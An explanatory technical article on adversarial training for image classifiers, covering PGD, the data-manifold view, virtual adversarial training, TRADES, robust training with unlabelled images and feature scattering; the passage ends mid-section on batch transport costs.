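# Adversarial training that uses relations between samples and the geometry of the data

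## What is adversarial training, and what does it ignore about the data?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm slightly alters each example to make the model err, and the model then learns from the altered example with its correct label. Researchers have developed and tested the method mainly on image classifiers. The standard form treats each image separately. Several groups have proposed variants that also use the relations between training images, or the shape of the region in which real images lie.

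Adversarial training defends against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the idea back to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct such inputs using gradients, which measure how the model's output responds to a small change in each input value. Since then, researchers have repeatedly published defences that they had tested on weak attacks and that stronger attacks later broke. NIST counts adversarial training among the few promising directions left, although the method loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs.

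### Norm balls and the perturbation budget

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, so we can think of it as a point in 3,072-dimensional space. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, also a list of 3,072 numbers, to the image.

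A norm measures the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest entry of δ, ignoring sign, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. The inputs within that budget form a ball around the original image, which is round for the ℓ2 norm and a cube for the ℓ∞ norm. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 adversarially trained models, uses the customary CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight of the 255 steps between dark and fully bright. The corners of this cube are at a Euclidean distance of about 1.74 from the image, well outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, which fits Bunzel's remark that the ℓ2 setting is the weaker threat.

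### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They train a model by solving

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and 𝒟 for the distribution of such pairs; 𝔼 is the average over that distribution. The loss L grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. S is the set of allowed perturbations δ, for instance all those with an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed change to a single image that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which searches for parameters that keep this worst-case loss small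 on average.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The image after t steps is xᵗ. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each of the 3,072 values and gives the rate at which the loss rises with that value. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value moves up or down by the same step size α. If the result is outside the ball, the projection Π returns it to the ball, which for the ℓ∞ cube means clipping each value to within ε of its original value. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the budget was 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the attack took seven steps of size 2 from a random starting point in the cube. A colour value of 100 would start between 92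 and 108, move by up to 2 at each step and stay in that range. The model then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images, and the process repeats with the next batch.

PGD only approximates the worst-case attack, so Mądry and colleagues tested how much its result depends on the starting point. For a handful of test images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points in the ball and found many different maxima with nearly the same loss. This is good evidence that gradient methods will rarely find something much worse, though Mądry and colleagues concede that it does not rule out isolated points with a far higher loss.

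Their 2017 CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy (accuracy on unchanged test images) of 87.3% and a robust accuracy (accuracy under a stated attack) of 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. Larger networks and synthetic training images have since raised both figures. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. As of April 2026, the model with the best known robust accuracy at 8/255 on the leaderboard came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Another entry, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% on AutoAttack but fell to 73.10% under a stronger attack. Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel found that the clean accuracy of the 98 CIFAR-10 models trained for the ℓ∞ budget was on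 average 12.0 percentage points below that of the best ordinary classifier, and 7.6 points below that of ordinary models with the same or a closely related architecture.

### What the recipe leaves out

The standard min-max objective contains no term relating one sample to another. Each image has its own perturbation δ, which affects only that image's loss, so finding the worst perturbations for a batch of 100 images splits into 100 separate problems. The other 99 images influence an attack only indirectly, through the parameters that the model has learned from them. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) mainly object that each perturbation follows the direction from its image to the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted class changes), regardless of where the neighbouring images lie. They argue that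 training on such perturbations distorts the overall arrangement of the data. Experiments are needed to determine whether this distortion does any harm.

The recipe also puts a ball of the same size and shape around every image. A clear image of a ship gets the same ball as a blurred image that might be a cat or a dog, although a change of eight steps could leave the first a ship and turn the second into something else. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best model misclassified, either without an attack or under AutoAttack, and asked three members of their team and GPT-4 to label the attacked versions. They classed 727 of them as invalid, meaning that at most one of the four raters gave the original label and no human gave it with high confidence. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like an object of a wrong class, and most of the human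 raters made the same mistake as the model.

The study is small, and all its human raters came from the research team. It also used attacks on an unusually robust model, and earlier work cited by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that such attacks are more likely to fool people. Still, the results are evidence against using one radius for every image. Some changes within the usual budget make an image's original label wrong, yet training and testing still penalise the model for not giving that label.

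### The data manifold

We need a description of where the data lie to decide how the ball should vary. The usual description is the manifold hypothesis, that real data lie on or near a smooth surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the input space. In *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) call d − k the codimension, where d is the dimension of the input space and k is the dimension of the manifold.

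If all the real data lie on a curve drawn on a sheet of paper, the curve has one dimension and the sheet has two, so the codimension, which is the difference, is 1. Moving a point along the curve is an on-manifold perturbation, and moving it off the curve is an off-manifold one. A two-dimensional surface in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images has, at each point, two independent directions along the surface and 3,070 at right angles to it. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, call the flat space of directions along the surface the tangent space, and the remaining directions normal. For photographs, a move along the surface might turn an object a little or change the light, while a move off it adds a pattern that real photographs do not contain.

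Far fewer directions run along the surface than away from it. On average, only 2/3,072 of a random perturbation's squared length, less than a tenth of one per cent, points along the surface. Attackers do not choose perturbations at random, so this fraction alone does not establish where adversarial examples lie. A norm ball extends equally far in both kinds of direction. Straight-line distance also ignores the shape of the surface, so two points can be close through the surrounding space but far apart along the surface, like neighbouring turns of a coiled spring.

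Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this picture to explain adversarial examples. If an attacker may start from any point on the manifold and move by up to ε, a robust classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. The tube has all 3,072 dimensions even when the manifold has two. A classifier can therefore be correct everywhere on the manifold and wrong just beside it. Their coverage theorems show that balls around a finite training set may fill very little of the tube.

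### How good is the evidence for the manifold?

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) argue for the hypothesis in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, though they call it controversial. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of common image collections, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which an image can vary locally. Their estimator uses distances to nearest neighbours. In a set of dimension k, the number of points within a small radius r grows like rᵏ, so they could estimate k from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with the radius. Their estimates were between 7 and 13 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, between 13 and 26 for CIFAR-10, and between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 150,528 values per image at the resolution they used.

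Each range comes from varying the number of neighbours the estimator used from 3 to 20, and a twofold spread is fairly large. The estimator also returns a number for any set of points, whether or not they lie on a manifold. Pope and colleagues therefore tested it on images from a generative network, varying only ten of the network's 128 inputs so that the true dimension could not exceed ten. The estimates settled near ten. Some other estimators gave unreasonable results on natural or synthetic images in preliminary trials, so the check supports this estimator but not dimension estimates in general. It also cannot show that photographs behave like the network's output.

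A single manifold is too simple a model of image data. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) presents evidence that common image collections consist of disconnected pieces, which class labels approximate well, and that the estimated dimension differs widely between classes in all but one of the collections studied. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell already give each class its own manifold, but they assume that all of these manifolds have the same dimension k. The safest interpretation is that images have few local degrees of freedom compared with their number of pixels, and that "the data manifold" is shorthand for several pieces of uncertain and unequal dimension. Methods that assume only few local degrees of freedom are therefore better supported than methods that need an accurate map of the manifold.

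### Two measures of the distance between distributions

Methods that use the structure of data often have to compare whole probability distributions, such as a model's predictions before and after a perturbation, or a batch of images before and after an attack. Two measures are common for making these comparisons.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p, over the same list of outcomes, is

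$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

KL divergence is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose a classifier gives two classes the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 for an image, and 0.6 and 0.4 for a perturbed version. The divergence is then about 0.23 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.31, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance. It also compares probabilities outcome by outcome, without accounting for how near the outcomes are to each other. Zhang and Wang note that KL divergence gives no useful gradient when two distributions share no points, because it reflects the lack of overlap but not how far apart the points are.

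The optimal transport distance measures how far. Treat one distribution, μ, as piles of earth and the other, ν, as holes of the same total size. A coupling γ is a plan that fixes how much earth goes from each pile to each hole, such that it empties every pile and fills every hole. Each unit moved from x to z has a cost c(x, z), and the distance is the least average cost over all couplings Π(μ, ν):

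$$\mathcal{D}(\mu,\nu)=\min_{\gamma\in\Pi(\mu,\nu)} \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\gamma}\,[c(x,z)].$$

When c is a distance, the result is also called the Wasserstein distance. For two batches of n samples, a coupling is an n × n table of non-negative weights whose rows and columns must add up to the weights of the samples. If a perturbation moves one point from 0 to 9 and another from 10 to 1, each point has moved by 9, but the optimal transport distance is only 1 because the optimal plan matches 0 with 1 and 10 with 9. The two samples have nearly swapped places, so the batch as a whole has hardly changed, and a measure that treats each sample separately would not reflect this.

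### Where structure can enter

Some methods keep the ball around each example and change how they choose the perturbation inside it. Zhang and Wang's feature scattering, for example, perturbs a batch jointly, using a criterion that uses no labels. Other methods change the allowed region itself. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replace the ball around each training example with its Voronoi cell, the set of points nearer to that example than to any other training example, so the region's extent depends on where the neighbouring examples are.

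Structure in the data can also be used to prove a certificate, which is a bound on error or loss that holds for every attack in a stated class. The class may concern the data as a whole, for instance every distribution within a given optimal transport distance of the training data. The robust accuracy gained from a new perturbation rule or region has to be measured in tests, and a better attack may later lower it. No attack in the stated class can break a valid certificate, but the bound may be too loose to be useful, or the class may leave out the attacks that matter.

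## How does virtual adversarial training find a harmful direction without labels?

The attack in standard adversarial training needs the correct label because it raises the loss on that label. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) uses the model's own prediction instead. For each input, it looks for the small change that most alters the predicted probabilities, then trains the model so that this change affects them less. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues introduced the method in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), then extended it and tested it on photographs in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). They wanted to reduce errors on ordinary inputs, especially in semi-supervised learning, where only a few of the training examples have labels. Other researchers later used the same idea to defend against attacks.

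### Local distributional smoothness

Let p(x, θ) be the list of class probabilities that a model with parameters θ gives for an input x. VAT compares this list with the one for a perturbed input x + r, using the KL divergence:

$$D(r,x,\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x,\hat\theta)\,\|\,p(x+r,\theta)\big).$$

Here θ̂ is a frozen copy of the current parameters, so training can only change the prediction for the perturbed input. The virtual adversarial perturbation is the change of length at most ε that makes D largest, and the local distributional smoothness (LDS) at x is the value that D then takes:

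$$r_{\mathrm{vadv}}=\arg\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon} D(r,x,\hat\theta),\qquad \mathrm{LDS}(x,\theta)=D(r_{\mathrm{vadv}},x,\theta).$$

Despite the name, a high LDS in this 2017 definition means the model is not smooth at x. The 2015 definition has a minus sign in front, which fits the name better.

Suppose a model gives a photograph a probability of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog. If the photograph shows a cat, an ordinary attack lowers the 0.6. VAT looks for the change that moves the 60:40 split furthest in either direction, which requires no knowledge of what the photograph shows. The full training objective adds the average LDS to the usual loss ℓ on the labelled examples:

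$$\ell(\text{labelled data},\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{x}\mathrm{LDS}(x,\theta).$$

The sum runs over all N inputs, with or without labels, and α sets its weight. If the model's prediction for an unlabelled input is wrong, the second term trains the model to make the same wrong prediction for nearby inputs, and only the labelled examples can correct this.

### From a zero gradient to the top eigenvector

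An ordinary attack follows the gradient of the loss from the original image. This fails for VAT because the gradient of D is zero there and gives no direction to follow. At r = 0 the two predictions are identical, so D is at its minimum of zero, and the gradient of a smooth function is zero at its minimum.

Miyato and colleagues therefore use the second derivatives. Near r = 0, with the value and the gradient both zero, the Taylor approximation of D is

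$$D(r,x,\hat\theta)\approx \tfrac12\, r^{\top} H r,$$

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of D with respect to the entries of r. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor of the stretch. If r has components c₁, c₂, … along the eigenvectors, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, then rᵀHr = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …. The squares of the components can add up to at most ε², so the sum is largest when the whole length of r lies along the first eigenvector u. The worst perturbation is therefore approximately εu, and the LDS is approximately ½ε²λ₁.

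For a CIFAR-10 image, H has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, and the time to compute its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of input values. Power iteration avoids most of this work. It starts from a random direction d, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication enlarges the component along u more than the others, so d turns towards u unless d started exactly perpendicular to u.

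The algorithm does not even need H itself, only the product Hd. A Hessian gives the rate at which the gradient changes, so VAT can estimate the product from the gradients at two nearby points, a technique known as finite differences:

$$Hd\approx\frac{\nabla_r D(\xi d)-\nabla_r D(0)}{\xi}=\frac{\nabla_r D(\xi d)}{\xi}.$$

The step ξ is very small, 10⁻⁶ in the 2017 experiments. The gradient at zero perturbation is zero, so each round of power iteration needs only one gradient, taken slightly away from the image.

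### The algorithm and its cost

One training update has these steps:

1. Take a batch of inputs and compute the model's predictions for them.
2. For each input, draw a random direction d of length 1.
3. Compute the gradient of D at r = ξd, and rescale it to length 1 to get a new d. Do this K times.
4. Set the perturbation to r = εd.
5. Compute D between the frozen prediction for x and the prediction for x + r, and take its gradient with respect to the parameters, with r held constant.
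6. Add α times this gradient to the gradient of the loss on a labelled batch, and update the parameters.

Backpropagation, the backward pass through the network that yields a gradient, takes the most computation. Step 3 takes K of these passes, step 5 takes one and the labelled loss takes one, so an update needs K + 2. Miyato and colleagues mostly used K = 1, which makes three passes. Ordinary training needs one pass, and training against the seven-step attack of Mądry and colleagues needs eight, including the one that updates the model.

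Increasing K did not lower the error in their tests. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the test error was 14.18% for K = 1, 14.19% for K = 2 and 14.25% for K = 4. Miyato and colleagues infer that λ₁ was much larger than λ₂, though they warn that other data and models may need more rounds. Having only ten classes also helps, because ten probabilities that add up to 1 can vary in only nine independent ways. At most nine of the 3,072 eigenvalues of H are therefore nonzero, and a single multiplication by H removes everything outside those nine directions.

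For small ε, the penalty is about ½αε²λ₁, so doubling the radius ε has the same effect as multiplying the weight α by four. Miyato and colleagues therefore fixed α at 1 and tuned only ε. For large ε, the approximation fails and the two settings are no longer interchangeable.

### An example with two inputs

We can work through a logistic model with two inputs by hand. It gives class 1 the probability σ(wᵀx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Let the weights be w = (3, 4), which has length 5, the predicted probability at x be p = 0.8, and ε = 0.5.

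The gradient of D for this model is (q − p)w, where q is the probability at x + r. At r = 0, q equals p, so the gradient is zero. The Hessian is p(1 − p)wwᵀ. Its top eigenvector is w/5 = (0.6, 0.8), with eigenvalue 0.16 × 25 = 4, and its other eigenvalue is zero. For both r = (0.3, 0.4) and r = (−0.3, −0.4), the quadratic approximation of the divergence is ½ × 0.5² × 4 = 0.50.

The quadratic approximation has the same value at r and −r, so it does not show which sign is worse. The exact KL divergences differ. Moving against w lowers the probability from 0.8 to about 0.25, which changes the predicted class and gives a divergence of about 0.67. Moving along w raises the probability to about 0.98, which only makes the model more confident and gives a divergence of about 0.30.

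In this model, the random starting direction determines the sign of the perturbation. From d = (1, 0), the probability rises slightly, the gradient is a small positive multiple of w, and VAT ends at (0.3, 0.4), the less harmful choice. From d = (−1, 0), it ends at (−0.3, −0.4). More rounds of power iteration would not change the sign, because multiplying by H never reverses the component along u. Half of all starting directions lead to the weaker perturbation. Every update draws a new starting direction, however, so both signs will occur during training.

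### Experiments on ordinary test error

To test whether the choice of direction matters, Miyato and colleagues compared VAT with random perturbation training, which is the same method with K = 0, so it keeps the penalty but uses the random direction unchanged. On MNIST, they trained a network with four hidden layers on all 60,000 labelled digits, giving it the pixels as a plain list without their arrangement in the image. They chose ε on 10,000 held-out training images and repeated the training ten times. They also trained a small convolutional network with only 1,000 labels on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and with 4,000 on CIFAR-10. For both, they used the remaining training images without labels and averaged three runs.

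| Test error on unchanged images | Random perturbation | VAT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all labels | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| MNIST, 100 labels | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 18.56% | 14.87% |
| CIFAR-10, all labels (larger network) | 6.30% | 5.81% |

VAT had the lower error in every case. With all MNIST labels, the difference was 20 of the 10,000 test images, and adversarial training with labels and an ℓ2 ball came close to VAT, with an error of 0.71%. VAT's advantage was clearer when labels were scarce. With 100 MNIST labels, random perturbation training also varied far more between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.30 points against 0.03 for VAT.

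A random direction is a poor choice in a space with thousands of dimensions. Under the quadratic approximation, its average effect depends on the mean eigenvalue. With ten classes and 3,072 input dimensions, the average effect is at most 9/3,072, or about 0.3%, of the effect of the worst direction. A longer random perturbation can partly compensate. On MNIST, Miyato and colleagues tried random perturbations with lengths up to 50, compared with up to 5 for VAT.

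Random directions also make the training updates noisier, which alone could explain the higher error. Miyato and colleagues tested this on MNIST, where the relative noise was up to three times that of VAT. They averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations, which should cut the noise to a third, and tuned α for this variant. The variant still did worse than VAT with α = 1, so part of the benefit seems to come from penalising the worst direction, not just from steadier updates.

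All the figures in the table are error rates on unchanged images, so they do not measure robustness to attack. Miyato and colleagues also tested networks on perturbed images, but only with virtual adversarial perturbations, which take one gradient step and use no label. A CIFAR-10 network trained with VAT withstood these better than one trained without it, but this is only weak evidence of robustness. They also tuned the radius ε for accuracy on held-out images rather than setting it to the largest change an attacker could make, and the best value for CIFAR-10 made the perturbed images barely recognisable.

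### How unlabelled points guide the smoothing

VAT depends on the data distribution only because the training inputs determine where the model has to be smooth. Miyato and colleagues illustrate this with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. Early in training, the classifier's boundary ran through clusters of points, and the LDS was high along it. Because the penalty is largest there, training moved the boundary out of the clusters, and each cluster took the label of the few labelled points in it.

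The result resembles label propagation, an older method that passes labels from labelled points to their neighbours. In a dense cluster, the balls of radius ε around neighbouring points overlap. If the prediction can barely change within each ball, it can change only slowly along a chain of neighbouring points, so a label at one end influences the prediction at the other. An empty region contains no balls, so the prediction can switch there without penalty.

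However, VAT does not explicitly use relations between samples. As in standard adversarial training, its penalty is a sum of terms that each depend on a single input, whereas feature scattering and versions of VAT for graphs can use links between samples. Miyato and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that VAT does not model how the inputs arise and suggested combining it with manifold learning.

Suzuki and Sato (2020) point out in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* that if two points of the same class are more than 2ε apart, their balls do not overlap, and VAT does not guarantee that they get the same prediction. A larger ε can make the balls overlap, but they may then extend across the true boundary into another class. Suzuki and Sato replace the added noise with transformations that should preserve the class, such as shifting, bending or recolouring an image, and search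 for the one that changes the prediction most. They report lower test error than VAT on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. However, people have to choose the transformations, so the knowledge of the data's shape comes from the designer and not from the training samples. Tangent-normal regularisation instead keeps small perturbations and separates those along the data manifold from those that leave it.

### TRADES

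*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) uses a penalty much like VAT's to defend against attacks. It splits the robust error, the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts. The natural error is the share that the model misclassifies without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lies within ε of the decision boundary. For the 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues, the natural error is 12.7% and the boundary error, estimated with PGD, is 41.5%, so most of its failures under attack were on images that it classified correctly without one.

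Only the natural error requires labels to reduce it. For two classes, let f be the model's score, whose sign gives the predicted class. Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)-R^*_{\mathrm{nat}}\;\le\;\psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f)-R^*_\phi\big)+\mathbb{E}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big).$$

The left side is the robust error minus the lowest natural error that any classifier could reach. On the right, φ is a smooth or piecewise linear substitute for the error count, such as the hinge loss φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0). R_φ is the average of φ on the labelled data, and R*_φ is the lowest possible average. The function ψ⁻¹ converts excess loss into excess error, and for the hinge loss it returns its input unchanged. The last term uses no labels. When a perturbation flips the prediction, f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, so their product is negative and φ is at least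 1. The term therefore counts every flip at least once.

Zhang and colleagues also show that no general bound of this form can be tighter, since some distributions and classifiers come arbitrarily close to it. In a test on the MNIST digits 1 and 3, the two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.007. That task is easy, with robust accuracy above 99%, and the bound is of little use for predicting how well a given photograph classifier will resist attack. PGD gives only a lower estimate of the maximum in the last term, so a small computed value does not prove that the true maximum is small.

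The training method that follows from the bound is TRADES. For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues drop ψ⁻¹ and extend the objective without a matching proof. *Towards* a KL form of it, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives a convenient description: TRADES minimises the largest KL divergence between the predictions for an input and for its perturbed version, alongside the usual loss. In one version,

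$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\frac1\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x,\theta)\,\|\,p(x',\theta)\big)\Big].$$

The second term in TRADES is VAT's penalty with a stronger search. On CIFAR-10, TRADES searches an ℓ∞ ball with ten steps of PGD instead of one round of power iteration. The gradient is again zero at the original image, so Zhang and colleagues add a little random noise to the image before starting the search.

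Increasing the weight 1/λ raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. With a small CIFAR-10 network, increasing it from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 44.7% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7%. With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 47.04% under the same attack for the model of Mądry and colleagues.

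This gap of almost ten points overstates the effect of the new loss. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, retrained the standard method with the shorter training schedule of TRADES and a slightly more efficient attack, which raised its robust accuracy to 52.93%. They then tested both models with MultiTargeted, a much stronger attack that searches separately for a perturbation towards each wrong class, using 200 steps and 20 random starts per class. Accuracy fell to 52.58% for TRADES and 47.10% for the retrained standard model, leaving a gap of about five and a half points.

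### Robust training with unlabelled images

The penalty in TRADES doesn't use labels, so unlabelled images can help to reduce it. More images are useful because a model can learn to resist attacks on its training images without resisting them on new ones. Uesato and colleagues note that the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had nearly 100% robust accuracy on its training images but only 46% on test images.

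Uesato and colleagues tested two ways to use unlabelled images. The first applies VAT's penalty to them, with ten steps of PGD as the attack. The second trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to label the unlabelled ones, and then runs standard adversarial training on all the images. A combination of the two, which they call UAT++, worked best.

Uesato and colleagues ran into two of VAT's difficulties. When they used neither a frozen copy of the parameters nor fixed labels, the model learned to give all classes equal probability on unlabelled images, which is perfectly smooth but useless for classification. The second was the sign problem from the logistic example. If the random starting point raises the probability of the predicted class, following the gradient of the KL divergence raises it further. They got better results by attacking the model's most probable class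 directly, as if it were the true label.

The main CIFAR-10 experiment used 4,000 labelled images and 32,000 unlabelled ones. Robust accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack was 54.1%, compared with 32.5% for the best method using only the 4,000 labelled images and 55.5% for a model given all 36,000 labels. One step was enough for low clean error but not for robustness. VAT's penalty with a ten-step attack beat a one-step version of VAT, adapted to the ℓ∞ ball, by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on SVHN.

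Even when the ordinary classifier assigned the wrong label to 48% of the unlabelled images, the resulting model was 6.3 points more robust than the purely supervised ones. Uesato and colleagues conclude that training on these images mainly makes the model's prediction more stable, whether or not that prediction is right.

Images from outside the dataset are a harder test. Uesato and colleagues took them from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered by web search, and used an ordinary classifier to select those most likely to belong to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They combined these with the full labelled training set:

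| Method and network depth | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, retrained, 34 layers | none | 87.08% | 52.93% | 47.10% |
| TRADES, 34 layers | none | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| UAT++, 34 layers | 200,000 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| UAT++, 34 layers | 500,000 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| UAT++, 106 layers | 200,000 | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

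At equal depth, 200,000 extra images improved on TRADES by 5.07 points under the weaker attack but by only 0.77 under the stronger one. Most of the improvement to 56.30% came with the deeper network, but the comparison includes no network of that depth trained without extra images, so it does not separate the effect of depth from that of the images. Uesato and colleagues found that the smaller networks could not fit the enlarged training set, so benefiting from the extra images may well require a deeper network. These results are well behind the current best on RobustBench, which uses a different attack.

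Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Their method, robust self-training, also labels the extra images with an ordinary classifier, but then trains with the TRADES loss. With 500,000 images from the same web collection, they beat the best earlier CIFAR-10 results by more than 5 points against several strong attacks. Uesato and colleagues lost accuracy when they used that many images, which they attribute to a larger share of the images belonging to none of the ten classes. How the images are selected therefore probably matters more than how many there are, although the two training methods also differ.

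SVHN comes with an extra labelled training set, so Carmon and colleagues could compare the effect of adding the same data with and without its labels. Adding it without labels improved robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, within 1 point of the improvement with labels.

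## How does feature scattering perturb a whole batch of samples together?

VAT perturbs each image separately, using the model's own prediction for that image. Feature scattering (Zhang and Wang, NeurIPS 2019) also needs no labels to find its perturbations, but it perturbs all the images in a batch jointly. It looks for the perturbations that maximize the optimal transport distance between the features of the perturbed batch and those of the original batch. The model then trains on the perturbed images with their correct labels.

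On their project page, *Feature Scattering Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) attribute two distortions of the data manifold to label-based attacks. The perturbations tilt the manifold where the decision boundary is close to it, and shrink the manifold where the boundary is further away by pulling samples towards the boundary. Zhang and Wang add that adversarial examples for different images share many of the same directions, so the perturbed images crowd together. They illustrate this on a toy dataset, which does not establish that photographs behave the same way.

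### Label leaking

Zhang and Wang also object to label-based attacks because of label leaking, in which a perturbation reveals the true label and the model learns to predict the label from the perturbation.

The logistic model with weights (3, 4) from the discussion of VAT shows how this can happen. Suppose an attacker takes one signed gradient step of size ε to raise the loss. The step subtracts ε from both inputs if the label is class 1 and adds ε to both if it is class 0, so the perturbation depends only on the label. A flexible network trained on such examples could learn to detect these two patterns and ignore the rest of the input. It would then do well against the same one-step attack but badly against any attack that leaves a different pattern. Perturbations from attacks with many steps depend on the image in more complicated ways, so the label is harder to infer from them.

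Feature scattering never passes the true labels to the step that computes the perturbation, but that step still gets some information about them. The perturbation depends on the model's outputs for the clean images, and late in training these outputs mostly agree with the labels. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang and Wang's paper pointed out that an ordinary attack can also avoid the true label by using a guessed one, and asked how feature scattering compares with adversarial training that uses such an attack. The question is fair because avoiding label leaking does not require comparing samples.

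### Two different objectives

Let μ be the clean batch, x₁ to xₙ, with weight 1/n on each image, and let ν be the perturbed batch, x′₁ to x′ₙ, with the same weights. Feature scattering solves

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta,x'_i,y_i)\quad\text{where}\quad \nu^*=\arg\max_{\nu\in S_\mu}\mathcal D(\mu,\nu).$$

S_μ contains every perturbed batch in which each image stays within ε of its original. The loss uses the images x′ᵢ from ν*, the batch in S_μ with the largest transport distance 𝒟 from the clean batch.

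This is a bilevel problem, in which an outer optimisation depends on the solution of an inner one with a different objective. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss L, while the attack raises 𝒟. In the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, training and the attack act on the same loss, so if the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is still small, no perturbation in the ball can make it large. Feature scattering has no such guarantee even with a perfect inner search, because the batch furthest away in transport distance need not be the one the model classifies worst. The perturbation could even lower the loss for some images.

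The difference also affects the gradient that updates the model. The perturbed images depend on the parameters θ, so the full derivative of the loss for one image is

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'}\,\frac{dx'}{d\theta}.$$

In a min-max problem, the second term drops out at the exact maximum (under mild conditions), because a small movement of x′ within the ball cannot raise the loss further. The term generally remains in a bilevel problem. The method's published code, in *attack_methods.py*, treats the perturbed images as fixed inputs to the update, so the update uses only the first term. This practical shortcut keeps the amount of computation in training low.

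### Measuring the distance between two batches

The features are the network's outputs just before the softmax layer, which turns them into probabilities. These outputs are called logits, and a CIFAR-10 classifier has ten of them, one for each class. If f(x) is the list of logits for image x, the cost of matching clean image i with perturbed image j is their cosine distance:

$$C_{ij}=1-\frac{f(x_i)^{\top}f(x'_j)}{\|f(x_i)\|_2\,\|f(x'_j)\|_2}.$$

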